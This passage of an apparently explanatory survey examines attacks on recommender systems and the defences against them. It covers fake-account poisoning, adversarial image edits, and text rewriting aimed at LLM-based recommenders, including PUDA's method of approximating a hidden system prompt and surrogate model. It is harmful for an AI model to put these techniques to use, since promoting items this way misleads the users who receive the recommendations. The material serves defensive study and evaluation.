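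Supervised detectors also tend to learn the traces of particular attacks. A detector trained on random and average attack profiles learns the patterns in their filler ratings, which an attacker can avoid by copying filler ratings from a real user. AUSH copies most of each profile this way, and CopyAttack copies all of its ratings from real users. Optimized attacks can also make resemblance to real ratings part of their objective, as Li and colleagues did by keeping fake ratings close to each item's usual ratings.

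When Mao and colleagues ran an existing detector on the IndirectAD attack, it ranked real accounts as more suspicious than fake ones. A low error rate on older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a new one. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each new detector prompts an attack that adapts to it.

Copied and optimized profiles can still be detected. CopyAttack's profiles, for instance, were far longer than those of typical users. Any attack with several accounts also has to connect many of them to the target item, directly or through a trigger. Signs of group activity should therefore remain useful longer than features that depend on how an attacker chooses filler items, although these signs weaken as the number of accounts falls.

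### Training that reduces the effect of fake data

Instead of deciding which accounts to remove, an operator can change how the model learns from all of them. Adversarial training makes rankings less sensitive to small changes in the model. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) gives Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) as the main example for recommenders. APR adds a second term to the ordinary training error L:

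L(θ) + λL(θ + Δ)

Here θ stands for the user and item vectors, and Δ is the small shift in those vectors that increases the error most. The operator chooses the maximum size of the shift and the weight λ. Each round of training finds Δ and then adjusts the vectors to reduce both terms.

For example, a user with the vector (2, 0.5) might have clicked on item i at (1.5, 1) but not on item j at (1.6, 0.4). The items score 3.5 and 3.4, so item i correctly ranks higher, by 0.1. If the user's vector moves by 0.5 in the worst direction, to about (2.08, 0.01), the scores become 3.13 and 3.33 and the order reverses. Adversarial training therefore keeps pushing the items' scores apart until the order survives such a shift.

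Adversarial personalized ranking (APR) should help if fake clicks move the vectors only slightly. But the fake clicks are also in the training data, and APR treats them like real ones, so it also widens the margin by which a fake account prefers the target item. An attack can also move an unpopular item's vector much further than the shift the operator trained the model to withstand.

Graph recommenders may need more protection than other models. *Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues) reports that combining the vectors of neighbouring users and items makes these models more vulnerable to fake profiles, and proposes a training framework designed for graph recommenders.

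Another approach weights each interaction by how trustworthy it seems. If the system gives each fake click a weight of 0.25, eight fake clicks on a target item count as much as two real clicks at full weight. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe methods that learn these weights during training. A related method, trimmed learning, leaves out the examples that the model fits worst.

Unusual data isn't necessarily fake. The first genuine fans of an obscure film also fit the model badly, so this kind of weighting can harm new items and people with rare tastes. An operator who looks only at average accuracy might not notice the harm.

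Adversarial training involves a similar tradeoff. A larger permitted shift gives more protection but makes it harder for the model to learn fine distinctions between items. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* says that robust models have difficulty performing well on new data. Its defence uses three models that improve one another's training data. The paper also presents an attack trained against this defence.

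### A limit that depends on the share of fake data

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever profiles the attacker writes. Yan and Van Roy (2009) proved one in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* for a class of methods they call linear. A linear method learns a probability distribution over people's tastes. If it trains on honest and fake accounts together, it learns a weighted average of the distributions it would have learned from each group alone. If 10% of the accounts are fake, the distribution learned from them starts with a weight of 10%.

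The system then updates these weights as a real user rates more items. Suppose each of the user's ratings has a probability of 0.8 under the honest distribution and 0.4 under the fake one. The odds in favour of the honest distribution start at 9 to 1 and double with each rating. After five ratings they are 288 to 1, and the fake data has almost no influence on the predictions for that user.

An attacker can try to prevent this by making fake accounts agree with honest ones on nearly everything. But then most of the predictions they produce are also correct. Yan and Van Roy turned this reasoning into a bound on distortion, the difference between predictions made with and without the fake accounts:

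distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln[1/(1 − r)]

Here r is the fraction of accounts in the training data that are fake, and n is the number of items the user has rated. The formula measures distortion as a difference between probability distributions. For predicted ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is at most the square root of half the formula's value. The table shows this limit.

| Fake share of accounts | 5 ratings by the user | 22 ratings | 100 ratings |
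|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| 50% | 0.263 | 0.126 | 0.059 |

If a system correctly predicts likes and dislikes 80% of the time without an attack, its accuracy for users with 22 ratings will stay at or above about 75% when 10% of accounts are fake. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest data.

However, the bound applies to an average over the items the user rates, and Yan and Van Roy state that it doesn't guarantee the safety of any particular item. With 10% fake accounts and 22 ratings, it would allow one prediction to change by 0.23 if the other 21 stayed the same. That is almost a full star on a five-star scale, which would satisfy someone promoting a single film.

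Nearest-neighbour methods have no such guarantee, because rating more products doesn't always remove fake accounts from a user's neighbourhood. Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which all honest users like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones, but each has left some pairs of products unrated. The attacker copies every honest account and fills in the unrated pairs with the opposite of the ratings honest users would give, so half of the accounts are fake.

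To predict a real user's rating of an odd-numbered product, the system looks for the closest matches among accounts that have rated it. A third of these matches are honest accounts and another third are copies of them, and both groups give the correct rating. The remaining third are copies of honest users who didn't rate the product. These copies give the wrong rating, and the search excludes the honest users they copy, so the prediction is 2/3 instead of 1. The proportions stay the same however many products the user rates, and the root-mean-square distortion remains at 0.24.

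Yan and Van Roy also ran a test with Netflix ratings of 500 films by 5,000 users. They trained on 4,000 users and added enough fake accounts to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training accounts. All the fake accounts promoted the same 250 films. A linear method and one that behaves linearly given enough data both stayed below the theoretical limit, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it.

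The robust methods were at least as accurate as the nearest-neighbour method for users with long histories. Yan and Van Roy call the accuracy of all three reasonable but not competitive with Netflix's own system, and they don't recommend using these algorithms in practice. The proof for linear methods doesn't automatically cover the matrix factorization and graph models that most recent attacks target.

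### Accounts that earn their influence

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), limit what each account can do until it has proved useful. Their influence limiter works separately for each person who receives recommendations, or for a group of people who receive identical ones:

1. An account rates an item, and the system records how much this changes the item's predicted rating for the recipient.
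2. The recipient later rates the same item.
3. If the account's change brought the prediction closer to the recipient's rating, the account gains credit. If it moved the prediction further away, the account loses credit.
4. The system restricts the account's next change so that the greatest possible harm doesn't exceed its credit plus a small starting allowance.

The operator chooses the total damage c to tolerate from n fake accounts, and each account starts with an allowance of c/n. For c = 10 and n = 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.01 units of damage. If its first rating reduces the prediction error by 0.03, it can do up to 0.04 units of damage on the next item. Whatever order the ratings come in, 1,000 fake accounts can't do more than 10 units of net damage.

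Unlike the bound for linear methods, this guarantee holds for any share of honest users. Rating honestly also maximizes an account's influence.

The limit applies to net damage over all items, so an attacker could rate many items accurately to build up credit, then use it to promote one target item. The system would have received useful ratings, but the people who see the target item would still get a bad recommendation.

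New honest users also start with almost no influence, so the system discards some of the information they provide. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest user grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also prove that any method with the same protection must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed person from someone guessing at random.

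Because a logarithm grows slowly, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 would multiply log(n/c) in the example by only 2.5. But protecting against an unlimited number would mean discarding everything that honest users contribute, so an operator still has to limit how many accounts an attacker can open.

The method also needs recipients to rate items that other accounts have already rated. On a service with a large catalogue, most pairs of users have rated few of the same items, so an account may never earn much influence over a particular person. The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker can often predict how a rating will affect later recommendations, and they leave protection against these delayed effects to future work.

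### Voting among many small recommenders

PORE guarantees that some of a user's recommendations will survive an attack. It trains many recommenders, each on the ratings of a small random group of users, and combines their votes. The method works with any recommendation algorithm. In the main experiments, each recommender votes for one item per user in its group, and the ten items with the most votes form that user's list.

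In a small example from Jia and colleagues, each recommender trains on a pair of accounts drawn from four real users and one fake. User 3 is in three of the pairs shown. The two recommenders trained without the fake account recommend item 1 to this user, and the one trained with it recommends item 2, so item 1 wins by two votes to one.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker completely controls the vote of every group that contains a fake account. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, and Jia and colleagues use groups of 200. With five fake accounts, a real user has about 2.26 contaminated votes for every clean one. Suppose the clean votes divide equally among three items, so each has one third of the clean total. To leave fewer than three of these in the top ten, the attacker has to raise eight other items to the same level. That takes 8 × 1/3 ≈ 2.67 times the clean total, more than the 2.26 the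 attacker controls, so all three items are certain to stay in the top ten.

If the clean votes divide among four items, each has only 0.25. Removing one then takes seven rivals and 1.75 votes, which the attacker can supply. PORE could therefore guarantee at most three items here. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of fake accounts, with groups of 500 users for MovieLens-1M.

| Fake accounts | MovieLens-100K (943 users) | MovieLens-1M (6,040 users) |
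|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 27 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits from the theorem. They require the most favourable split of clean votes, which recommenders trained on different random groups are unlikely to produce, so PORE can certify only lower numbers for actual users. Those numbers still improve on a guarantee that Jia and colleagues adapted from image and text classifiers. On the larger MovieLens-10M dataset, that guarantee fell to zero with a single fake account.

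On MovieLens-1M, PORE could protect part of a user's list against three fake accounts, the number Mao and colleagues used in one attack on that dataset. It can't guarantee any protection against 60 accounts, the usual 1% budget, because a user then has about 170 contaminated votes for every clean one. Such an attack could still fail, because one fake account among 500 users rarely controls a recommendation. In tests by Xie and colleagues, 60 fixed-recipe accounts had almost no measurable effect.

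The guarantee also holds if each fake account rates every film. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting profile length could give stronger results.

Even when PORE's guarantee holds, a promotion attack can succeed. If eight of ten recommendations survive, the target item can still take one of the other two places in every user's list. To rule this out, PORE would have to guarantee all ten, which the table shows is possible only on MovieLens-1M with one fake account under ideal conditions. Jia and colleagues designed PORE to defend against attacks that make recommendations worse overall, and they leave a limit on how many people see a target item to future work.

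Voting seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these datasets. Jia and colleagues measured Precision@10, the share of the ten recommended items that the user had rated but the researchers had held back. With voting, Precision@10 for item-based filtering went from 0.331 to 0.333 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.270 to 0.263 on MovieLens-1M. For BPR, it rose from 0.350 to 0.352 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.324 to 0.363 on MovieLens-1M.

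However, these comparisons used groups of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than those in the table. Larger groups are more likely to contain a fake account, so the guarantee disappears beyond 6 fake accounts on MovieLens-100K and 13 on MovieLens-1M, compared with 10 and 27 for the smaller groups. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for different group sizes but acknowledge that very small groups make recommendations worse.

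The main experiments trained 100,000 recommenders for each dataset. These small recommenders can train in parallel, but users get votes only from the groups that include them. On a service with 100 million users, 100,000 groups of 5,000 would give each user about five votes, too few to fill a list of ten.

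## Altering an item's images

A seller can affect recommenders such as VBPR by editing only a product picture, without adding accounts or clicks. These recommenders compute part of each score from the picture's features, the numbers an encoder produces from it, so changing the pixels changes the item's score for every user.

Let X be the original picture and δ the change to its pixels. Most image attacks choose δ to do one of two things:

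- maximize the target item's total score over the users the attacker wants to reach
- minimize the distance between the features of X + δ and those of a popular item's picture

Many also forbid changing any pixel value by more than a limit ε, so that the picture still looks much the same.

### One gradient step

Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, change the picture in small steps:

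new pixel value = old pixel value + step size × sign of the gradient

A pixel value's gradient is how much the score would rise if that value rose by one. Suppose three pixel values are 120, 200 and 64, on a scale from 0 to 255, and their gradients are +0.0002, −0.0001 and +0.0003. A step of size 1 changes them to 121, 199 and 65, and the score rises by about 0.0006.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If the score's gradient with respect to these values had an average size of 0.0001, changing one value by 1 would typically raise the score by only about 0.0001. Changing every value by 1, each in the direction that raises the score, would raise it by about 15, provided the gradients stayed roughly constant. A change too small to see can therefore have a large effect, because the small gains add up.

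The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones and pulls the picture back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 steps of at most one unit, because beyond that they noticed noise in the white backgrounds of product photos.

### Imitating popular items

TAaMR, which Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra published in 2020, uses FGSM and PGD to fool the image classifier that supplies the features. According to *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), the attack alters a picture until the classifier assigns it to the most popular class of items. If shirts outsell sandals, the attacker makes the classifier label a picture of a sandal as a shirt. The attacker needs the classifier and the name of a popular class, but not the recommender's user vectors.

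A picture in a popular class doesn't necessarily rank high, since most items in that class don't either. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, therefore attack the ranking directly. They propose three attacks that require different kinds of access:

- **INSA** raises the item's score over all users. The attacker needs the trained model's user vectors as well as the encoder, so this is an insider attack.
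- **EXPA** moves the picture's features towards those of a best-seller. The attacker needs the encoder and the best-seller's picture.
- **c-SEMA** pastes the best-seller into the picture as a visible inset, for example jeans beside a pair of shoes with the text "match your jeans". The attacker only needs to know what sells well.

Liu and Larson tested the attacks on data from Amazon men's clothing and Tradesy.com, each with about 34,000 users, and targeted 1,000 cold items. For each user, an ordinary BPR model first selected 1,000 candidate items. They added one held-out test item and the targeted cold item, and a recommender that uses images ranked all 1,002. INSA and EXPA could change each pixel value by up to 32, an eighth of the full range.

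Before the attack, a cold item reached the top five for an average of 35 users across three recommenders. INSA raised this to more than 20,000. c-SEMA got the item into the top five for 582 Amazon users on DVBPR, a recommender that trains its own encoder. A random ordering of 1,002 items would put it there for about 171.

This arrangement puts every target among the candidates. Liu and Larson justify it by noting that platforms add some cold items to people's lists so that these items can collect interactions. On a service that doesn't do this, the first stage would probably never pass a cold item to the model that uses its image.

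Results also depend on which best-seller the attacker copies. On Tradesy.com, the most popular item was a grey coat whose own hit rate was rather low, which limited how well EXPA and c-SEMA worked. Copying an item's looks gains little if the item sells because of its price or brand. Similarly, when Cohen and colleagues replaced a target's picture with that of the most popular item in its category, the target rose by thousands of places on average, but its hit rate stayed close to zero.

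IPDGI (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also imitates popular items, but it creates the picture with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that IPDGI groups similar pictures into clusters and moves the target's features towards those of the most popular item in its cluster. A sandal would thus imitate a popular sandal rather than a pair of jeans. The attacker needs a collection of item pictures, a way to compute their features and some measure of popularity.

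### Estimating the gradient from rankings

Cohen and colleagues object that earlier image attacks require access to the recommender's internal representation of items or complete knowledge of the system. In their own setting, which they call black-box, the attacker knows the encoder, often a public network, and can see how the recommender scores or ranks the target.

The method splits the gradient into two parts:

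effect of a pixel on the score = effect of the features on the score × effect of the pixel on the features

The attacker uses the public encoder to compute how changes to the picture affect its features. To estimate how each feature affects the score, the attacker uploads slightly different versions of the picture and records how the score changes. Suppose there are only two features. One version raises the first feature by 0.1, and the score rises by 0.02. Another raises both features by 0.1, and the score falls by 0.01. The first feature then has an effect of 0.2 per unit, and the second has an effect of −0.3.

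The encoder in the experiments produces 2,048 features, so an exact solution would take 2,048 uploads per step. Cohen and colleagues instead used 32 and chose the smallest set of effects consistent with the results. This worked better than the exact solution, which fitted the random versions too closely and failed to raise the hit rate. If the attacker sees only the target's rank, the method uses 1 − (rank / number of items) as the score.

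In the main test, the attacker knows one user's history and opens an account with the same history to observe the results. The table shows the share of 100 random user-item pairs in which the item reached the user's top 20 on VBPR. Without an attack, this share was close to zero.

| What the attacker sees | Amazon clothing | Amazon electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (white-box) | 91% | 60% |
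| Scores | 58% | 27% |
| Complete ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

The attack worked on electronics even though pictures improved VBPR's AUC there by only 2%, compared with 23% for clothing. So a recommender can give pictures enough weight to be exploited while gaining little accuracy from them. The 50% in the last row is odd, since that attacker sees less than the attackers in the two rows above.

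Each picture behind these percentages was optimized for a single person, so no one picture reached half of all users. Each also took 640 uploads, which would take 21 months if a shop allowed one picture change a day. When Cohen and colleagues aimed one picture at the general population and showed the attacker only the top 1% of the ranking, it reached about 1.6% of users. In the clothing data, that top 1% contains more than 4,500 items, far more than anyone would scroll through.

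### Adding other people's histories

AUV-Fusion, an attack from Ling and colleagues, uses the interaction histories of 10% of users and needs neither the encoder nor the recommender's outputs. It computes vectors for these users from their interactions and the pictures of the items they chose. A small network uses the vectors to compute a change to a diffusion model's compressed version of the target item's picture, and the diffusion model generates the new picture from the changed version.

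That small network is trained to produce a new picture that keeps the original's meaning and visual structure, and whose features resemble the users' vectors. The features come from a public image network, in place of the victim's unknown encoder.

The targets were the ten items with the fewest interactions in each dataset. The table compares HR@20 for AUV-Fusion and SPAF, a 2024 attack that copies the visual style of popular items and was the strongest alternative in all four cases.

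| Victim model | Dataset | SPAF | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | Amazon men's clothing | 1.19% | 4.51% |
| VBPR | Tradesy.com | 1.37% | 1.37% |
| DVBPR | Amazon men's clothing | 0.56% | 0.63% |
| DVBPR | Tradesy.com | 0.73% | 0.76% |

Only the first row shows a large advantage, equal to about 1,100 more users. Ling and colleagues don't report hit rates for the unedited pictures, so the gain over no attack is unknown. When they left out the injected change and only regenerated the picture with the diffusion model, HR@20 in the first row was still 2.28%, almost twice SPAF's. Either regeneration itself raises the hit rate, or these items already ranked fairly well.

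Ling and colleagues also use Liu and Larson's published code and a two-stage ranking. If they too insert the target among about 1,000 candidates, ranking them at random would give an HR@20 of about 2%, and three of the four AUV-Fusion results would be below chance.

In the same black-box experiments, INSA's HR@5 on VBPR and Amazon men's clothing was 0.12%, or about 40 users. Liu and Larson's test used different targets, but INSA probably did worse here mainly because it had no access to the user vectors.

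### From the upload to the ranking

All of these attacks depend on what the platform does with an uploaded picture. Liu and Larson round their pixel values so that the picture can be saved in a standard format, and report that compression doesn't eliminate the threat. But a platform may also crop and resize pictures, as Wang, Cao and colleagues assume for video covers. Cohen and colleagues' method looks especially fragile because it relies on measuring differences between nearly identical uploads, and processing could erase those differences.

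An attacker could plausibly know the encoder if a platform uses a public one unchanged. This is less plausible if the platform has adapted the network to its own data or trained one from scratch, as DVBPR does. AUV-Fusion does not assume that the attacker knows the encoder, and its advantage on DVBPR is small.

The experiments also provide little evidence about established items. Liu and Larson's targets had no interactions, and Ling and colleagues chose the least popular items. Cohen and colleagues drew targets at random, but the average item had only 2.3 interactions in their clothing data and 6.9 in electronics. If an item has past interactions, its VBPR score also includes a part learned from clicks, which a new picture can't change directly.

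Liu and Larson suggest that platforms stop sellers from changing an item's picture once the item has started to collect interactions. This would block attacks on warm items with little effort, though honest sellers sometimes need to replace a bad photo. It wouldn't protect cold items, whose first picture may already be manipulated.

### Training against altered pictures

Tang, Du and colleagues proposed the best-known defence, AMR, in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018). AMR trains the model to withstand worst-case shifts in the image features, whereas APR does this for shifts in the user and item vectors.

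AMR alters image features rather than pixels during training because training on altered pixels would require updating the whole encoder, which is slow and prone to overfitting on sparse interaction data. The encoder therefore remains as easy to fool as before. AMR only makes the recommender less sensitive to moderate changes in the encoder's output.

AMR also improved ordinary accuracy. With 999 sampled alternatives, HR@10 rose from 0.183 to 0.203 on Pinterest data and from 0.175 to 0.186 on Amazon women's clothing. For cold items on Pinterest, AMR's HR@10 was 74% higher than VBPR's.

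AMR has done less well at protecting against attacks. Liu and Larson found that it didn't stop theirs. In Ling and colleagues' tests on Amazon men's clothing, AUV-Fusion's HR@5 was 0.95% on AMR, compared with 2.05% on VBPR. But the three older attacks all had higher hit rates on AMR than on VBPR. SPAF's, for example, was 0.49% on AMR and 0.24% on VBPR. AMR may simply rank cold items higher in general. Hit rates for unedited pictures would have shown whether it does, but Ling and colleagues don't report them.

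Hardening the encoder doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) cites a study in which adversarial training of the encoder failed to protect the recommender. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* instead reconstructs each picture before encoding it, to remove the added noise. On Amazon men's clothing, the FGSM version of TAaMR changed scores by an average of 2.6 to 10.6 without reconstruction and 0.1 to 0.5 with it. Reconstruction can't remove a visible inset such as c-SEMA's, because the inset is part of what the picture shows.

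In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) extend adversarial training to recommenders that use both pictures and text. They found that the users who respond most to a change in an item's picture are often not those who respond most to a change in its text. Altering both without coordination therefore pulls the item towards two different audiences, and training against such changes prepares the model for a weaker attack than it could face. During training, their defence, UAT-MC, favours changes for which the picture and text gradients point in the same direction. It treats every item as a possible target, since the operator can't know which one an attacker will choose.

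The tests of the UAT-MC defence used 100 items with five interactions each and a white-box attacker who can shift the stored image and text features by up to 10% of their length. The table shows HR@50 before and after the strongest attack tested, which uses PGD and coordinates the image and text changes. The last column shows how much the defence lowers Recall@10 on ordinary recommendations. MMGCN is a graph recommender.

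| Victim model and Amazon dataset | No defence | UAT-MC | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby products | 0.67% → 4.14% | 0.62% → 1.54% | 5% |
| VBPR, sports | 0.03% → 7.28% | 0.02% → 0.03% | 13% |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.04% → 1.44% | 0.03% → 0.04% | 13% |
| MMGCN, baby products | 0.62% → 3.42% | 0.48% → 0.52% | 17% |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.02% → 0.58% | 0.03% → 0.04% | 18% |
| MMGCN, clothing | 0.01% → 9.13% | 0.02% → 0.03% | 8% |

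On VBPR with the sports data, the attack raises an item's audience from about 9 users to about 2,600 when the model is undefended, and UAT-MC keeps it at about 9. UAT-MC also lowers recall by a sixth. Xian and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable, but many operators would hesitate to accept it to prevent an attack they may never face.

Most of the protection comes from ordinary adversarial training, because the same defence without coordination gives similar results in four of the six rows. Coordination clearly helps only in the other two, where it lowers VBPR's hit rate after the attack from 2.45% to 1.54% on baby products and from 0.31% to 0.04% on clothing.

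The defence also depends on training against shifts as large as the attack's. With VBPR on the sports data, a 10% FGSM attack raised the hit rate by about 10% in relative terms when the model was trained against 10% shifts, but multiplied it by almost 25 when the model was trained against 5% shifts. The experiments alter stored features directly, so they don't show how far a real change to a picture would shift those features.

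Xian and colleagues say that their training works partly by disrupting the local gradient information that attacks rely on. Their tests could therefore overstate how well the training protects a model, because both attacks they used follow the model's gradients. An attacker doesn't need those gradients to estimate the effect of each change from rankings, as Cohen and colleagues do, or to paste a best-seller into the picture.

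## Rewriting an item's text, including for recommenders built on language models

Attacks on an item's text try to change the wording of its title or description while keeping the meaning, because readers can see any change to the words. In a photograph, by contrast, an attacker can shift every pixel by one unit without changing how it looks.

### Why wording affects a ranking

Many news recommenders encode each headline as a vector and score it by taking the dot product with a vector built from the headlines a reader has clicked. Suppose a reader's vector is (1, 1.5). A headline about a city's new budget has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and scores 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. A version that opens with a family affected by the budget has the vector (0.7, 0.5) and scores 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45. The facts are the same, but the new headline moves the article ahead of all those that score between 1.05 and 1.45.

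These models learn from clicks, so they learn which wording attracts readers as well as which subjects do. This can be a flaw, but it can also be useful. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) note in *PACT*, a paper on defending news recommenders, that writing style can carry information about a reader's preferences. A model that ignored wording entirely would lose that information.

In a recommender built on a language model, item titles and descriptions are part of the prompt. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027), in *GuardAgent*, argue that recommendations then depend mainly on text, so rewriting an item's text becomes a more effective way to promote it and is harder to detect. The measured effects of simple edits are smaller than we would expect from this argument.

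### Replacing words and imitating popular items

*Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies edits to an item's text at ranking time. The attacker doesn't know the model but can query it and see its recommendations. Yang and colleagues reuse six such attacks and group them by how much text they change:

- **Characters:** DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation.
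- **Words:** TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and BertAttack replaces them with words that fit the context.
- **Sentences:** the attacker adds a few positive words at the end of the title, or has a GPT model rewrite all of it.

TextFooler starts by looking for the words that influence the output most. If deleting "beginner" from a guitar's title changes its score by 0.3 and deleting "black" changes it by 0.01, the attacker tries replacements for "beginner" first.

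The replacements don't always preserve the meaning, though they should. In an example from *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the two word-level methods changed the title of an eyebrow pencil. TextFooler replaced the brand name with an ordinary noun, and BertAttack replaced the word "eyebrow".

Zhao and colleagues tested the four character-level and word-level attacks on SPRec, a recommender built on a language model. They targeted the five least popular items in each of three datasets and trained SPRec on the edited titles, so the edits also poisoned the training data. The table shows HR@50 and, for comparison, how often a random ordering of the catalogue would put a given item in the top 50.

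| Dataset | No attack | Range over the four attacks | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.032% | 0.016% to 0.032% | 0.09% |
| Goodreads (books) | 0% | 0.019% to 0.066% | 1.2% |
| Steam (games) | 0.084% | 0.095% to 0.127% | 0.16% |

On the beauty data, three of the four edits lowered the hit rate and the other left it unchanged. The best result on Goodreads corresponds to about four of 6,031 users, and no edit got a target into anyone's top ten on Goodreads or Steam. Zhao and colleagues conclude that small edits give limited or unstable promotion because these recommenders depend on deeper features of the text.

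TextSimu, from *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (2025), makes larger changes. It uses several cooperating language-model agents to rewrite the target's description so that it resembles those of popular items. This is like moving a picture's features towards those of a best-seller, but with text. The descriptions it imitates are normally public.

Zhao and colleagues object that such rewriting often misrepresents the item, or adds misleading descriptions that users and moderators can easily spot. A rewriter that imitates descriptions of popular headphones might copy their claims along with their style, and describe a cheap pair as noise-cancelling when it lacks the feature.

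### Rewriters trained on ranking gain

An attacker can train a language model to write text that ranks well instead of guessing which style will help. Two methods do this.

ATR, from *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024), includes a version that fine-tunes the rewriter in two stages. The rewriter first learns the style of the domain, such as news headlines. It then learns to produce fluent text and raise the item's score at the same time. In the news version that Chen and colleagues use, the promotion part of the training loss for each reader and article is

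max(highest score in the catalogue − article's score + margin, 0)

If a reader's top article scores 3.0, the target scores 1.2 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 1.9. The loss falls to zero only when the target outscores every other article by at least the margin. To compute it, the attacker learns a mapping from the language model's internal vectors to those of the recommender's news encoder. The attacker therefore needs the readers' scores and a copy of the encoder, which makes this a white-box attack.

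*LANCE* (2025) uses feedback from the recommender instead of gradients. One language model, the Explorer, writes versions of each headline in five writing styles, three sentiments and six personas. The attacker observes how the recommender ranks them and pairs more successful versions with less successful ones. A second model, the Reflector, trains on these pairs until it tends to write the more successful kind. It can then rewrite new headlines without further feedback.

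Chen and colleagues trained both attacks on 3,000 articles from MIND, a public dataset of news clicks. A publisher would have to submit several versions of each article and see how each one ranks for many readers, which no ordinary publisher can do.

Chen and colleagues tested three news recommenders, NAML, NRMS and LSTUR, using 300 other articles as targets, 100 each from low, middle and high popularity bands. Each attack rewrote all 300 headlines at once, and the recommender ranked the full catalogue of 42,416 articles for 50,000 combinations of user and reading history. The table shows how many places the average target gained. The figures for prompted rewriting, in which a language model improves the headline without training on rankings, are calculated from the average ranks they report.

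| Attack | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted rewriting | −98 | +196 | −384 |
| ATR | +1,215 | +1,789 | +672 |
| LANCE | +1,444 | +2,275 | +959 |

Asking a language model for a more engaging headline made the average target rank lower on two of the three recommenders. ATR and LANCE did better even though they used a smaller language model than the prompted attack, so training on rankings seems to matter more than the language model's general ability.

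But a gain of 2,275 places is only about 5% of the catalogue, and the average target started near the middle. With LANCE on NRMS, a reader's top 50 contained an average of 0.315 targets, out of 300 in the catalogue. A random ordering would give 0.354. Prompted rewriting gave 0.395, although it barely changed the average rank. Chen and colleagues don't report this figure for the original headlines, so the results don't show whether LANCE raised or lowered the number of targets in the top 50.

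The attacks instruct a language model to rewrite headlines while preserving names, events, quantities and the degree of certainty. The main tests use its output without checking the meaning, so some of the gain could come from headlines that changed the facts. The rewritten headlines also replaced the originals in readers' histories, which changes the readers' vectors, so a publisher who rewrote a single headline could get a different result.

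### Adding fake accounts to a rewritten title

A recommender built on a language model gives the model a fixed instruction, the system prompt, along with the user's history. Operators usually keep this prompt secret. PUDA, the attack that Zhao and colleagues propose, assumes that the attacker knows neither the prompt nor the model. The attacker does have 20% of the real interactions, can make a limited number of queries and can open fake accounts equal to 2% of users. The attack has five steps:

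1. A language model reads real histories together with the item each person chose next, and proposes instructions that could produce those choices.
2. The attacker scores each instruction on a surrogate model, then combines and varies the best ones until the top score stops improving.
3. The attacker slightly alters some real histories, asks the victim model for its recommendations, and trains the surrogate on the answers and the real data.
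4. A language model rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of items that the surrogate often recommends.
5. The surrogate helps to write the fake profiles. Each starts with a popular item, and the attacker keeps adding whichever candidate makes the profile most similar to the average real history. The candidates include the surrogate's suggestions, best-sellers and the targets.

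The second step scores an instruction by how well it predicts people's choices, not by how well it reproduces the victim model's answers, so it may find a prompt that works well rather than the hidden one. The surrogate in the experiments was a smaller model from the same Llama family as the victim, so the test shows transfer between closely related models.

The table converts the reported HR@50 into approximate numbers of users. The two middle columns show averages over the four simple title edits, the first without fake accounts and the second with randomly written ones.

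| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Title edits alone | Title edits and random profiles | PUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 805 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 37 |
| Goodreads | 121 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Steam | 598 | 25 | 34 | 38 | 49 |

PUDA has the highest hit rate on two datasets and ties with PuncAttack on Goodreads, where PuncAttack used no fake accounts. The absolute gains are very small. On the beauty data, the attacker would run 805 accounts to reach about 24 more people.

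The main results make it hard to tell how much of PUDA's gain comes from the title, because they cover each simple edit with and without fake accounts but PUDA only with them. In a separate test that varies the number of fake accounts, Zhao and colleagues describe the hit rate without any only as non-zero, and report that it rises steadily as accounts are added.

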